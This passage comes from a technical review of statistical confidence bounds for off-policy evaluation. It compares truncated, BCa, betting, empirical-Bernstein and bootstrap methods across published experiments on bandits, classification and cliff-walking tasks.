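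The limit may be loose, since the probability would be at most 1 − 0.95¹⁸, or 60%, if the tests were independent. But the tests share training data, and the erratum does not establish whether this smaller figure applies. An analyst could keep the total at 5% by running each of the 18 tests at δ/18. With a fixed threshold, the truncated bound would then need about 1.8 times as much data.

The version in the experiments also reused old test data in later rounds. Those data had already influenced which policies came next, so the guarantee for a single test is no longer exact after the first change of policy. Thomas and colleagues expected the resulting error to be small compared with the conservatism of the truncated bound, which is plausible but less reassuring for BCa, because BCa has almost no safety margin.

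### Later comparisons

The team that developed the truncated bound ran the 2015 experiments, which cover only a few tasks. Most results are averages over 100 trials, but some of the advertising results are averages over only ten. Hoeffding and empirical Bernstein clearly fail, because their bounds are off by many orders of magnitude. It is less certain that the truncated bound is the best of the exact bounds, because none of these experiments includes a betting bound or Gaffke's.

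Later studies fill some of the gaps, mostly for problems with a single decision. In *Anytime-valid off-policy inference for contextual bandits*, Waudby-Smith, Wu and colleagues (2022) compared two kinds of confidence sequence on simulated data, one based on betting and the other on a formula similar to empirical Bernstein that doesn't need the range. The betting method was tighter, both with ordinary weighted rewards and with a variant that uses predictions. The formula is easier to compute and requires the same assumptions.

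The variant subtracts a predicted reward before weighting, then adds back the average prediction for the new policy's actions. This leaves the mean unchanged and, if the predictions are good, reduces the variance. But it can produce large negative values, which the betting method doesn't allow. Waudby-Smith and colleagues therefore cap each prediction at k divided by the weight, so that no value falls below −k. The largest permitted bet on a mean of m then shrinks from 1/m to 1/(m + k). In their simulations, where rewards were easy to predict, a larger k narrowed the intervals when there was a lot of data but widened them when there was little.

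Betting also did better in Bourigault and Bourigault's router experiments, where it needed about a fifth fewer requests than empirical Bernstein. This advantage is modest compared with the one in the ten-step example, where the weights multiply over several decisions.

Phan and colleagues compared their own upper bound with those from Hoeffding, Anderson, empirical Bernstein and Student's t, using unweighted variables between 0 and 1 and δ = 0.05. Their bound was tighter than Hoeffding and empirical Bernstein for all three distributions. It was clearly tighter than Anderson's when the long tail was on the upper side, and about equal otherwise. Student's t made too many errors in small samples from two of the distributions, one of which had a long upper tail. The errors on that distribution fit the skewness formula, since these were upper bounds.

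Kuzborskij and colleagues also used their bounds to choose among three policies on eight classification data sets, with 1,484 to 28,056 records each. Averaged over ten trials, the policies chosen with their self-normalised bound earned a reward of 0.90 or 0.91 on every data set. Average rewards ranged from 0.70 to 0.91 for implicit exploration with empirical Bernstein, and from 0.21 to 0.71 for an approximate empirical-likelihood bound. Chebyshev's inequality was too loose to select any policy on seven of the eight data sets.

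They set δ to 0.01 but raised it to 0.05 for two data sets because every bound was uninformative there. They didn't test Thomas's bound. Their own bound ranked first in these experiments, but not in the later comparison by Sakhi and colleagues, who were also testing their own method.

Two studies examine bootstraps of estimates that don't use importance weights. *Bootstrapping Fitted Q-Evaluation for Off-Policy Inference* (2021) repeatedly fits a function that predicts future rewards under the evaluation policy, then bootstraps the result. In a cliff-walking task, its intervals were narrower than ones based on a concentration inequality, even when the two policies were the same. With 10 episodes they contained the true value too rarely, and the paper recommends the method for more than 50. *Statistical Bootstrapping for Uncertainty Estimation in Off-Policy Evaluation* (2020) proves that a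 bootstrap of this general kind is valid with enough data and enough coverage of the evaluation policy's actions, but warns that real problems often don't meet these conditions. Its remedies performed well in experiments, but the resulting intervals could be biased or too wide.

*A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* notes that an estimator's stability under different settings can be more informative than its overall rank in a benchmark. An analyst can check the stability of these bounds before looking at any returns by simulating data with similar weights and a known performance, then measuring how much each bound changes when the threshold or λ is poorly chosen.
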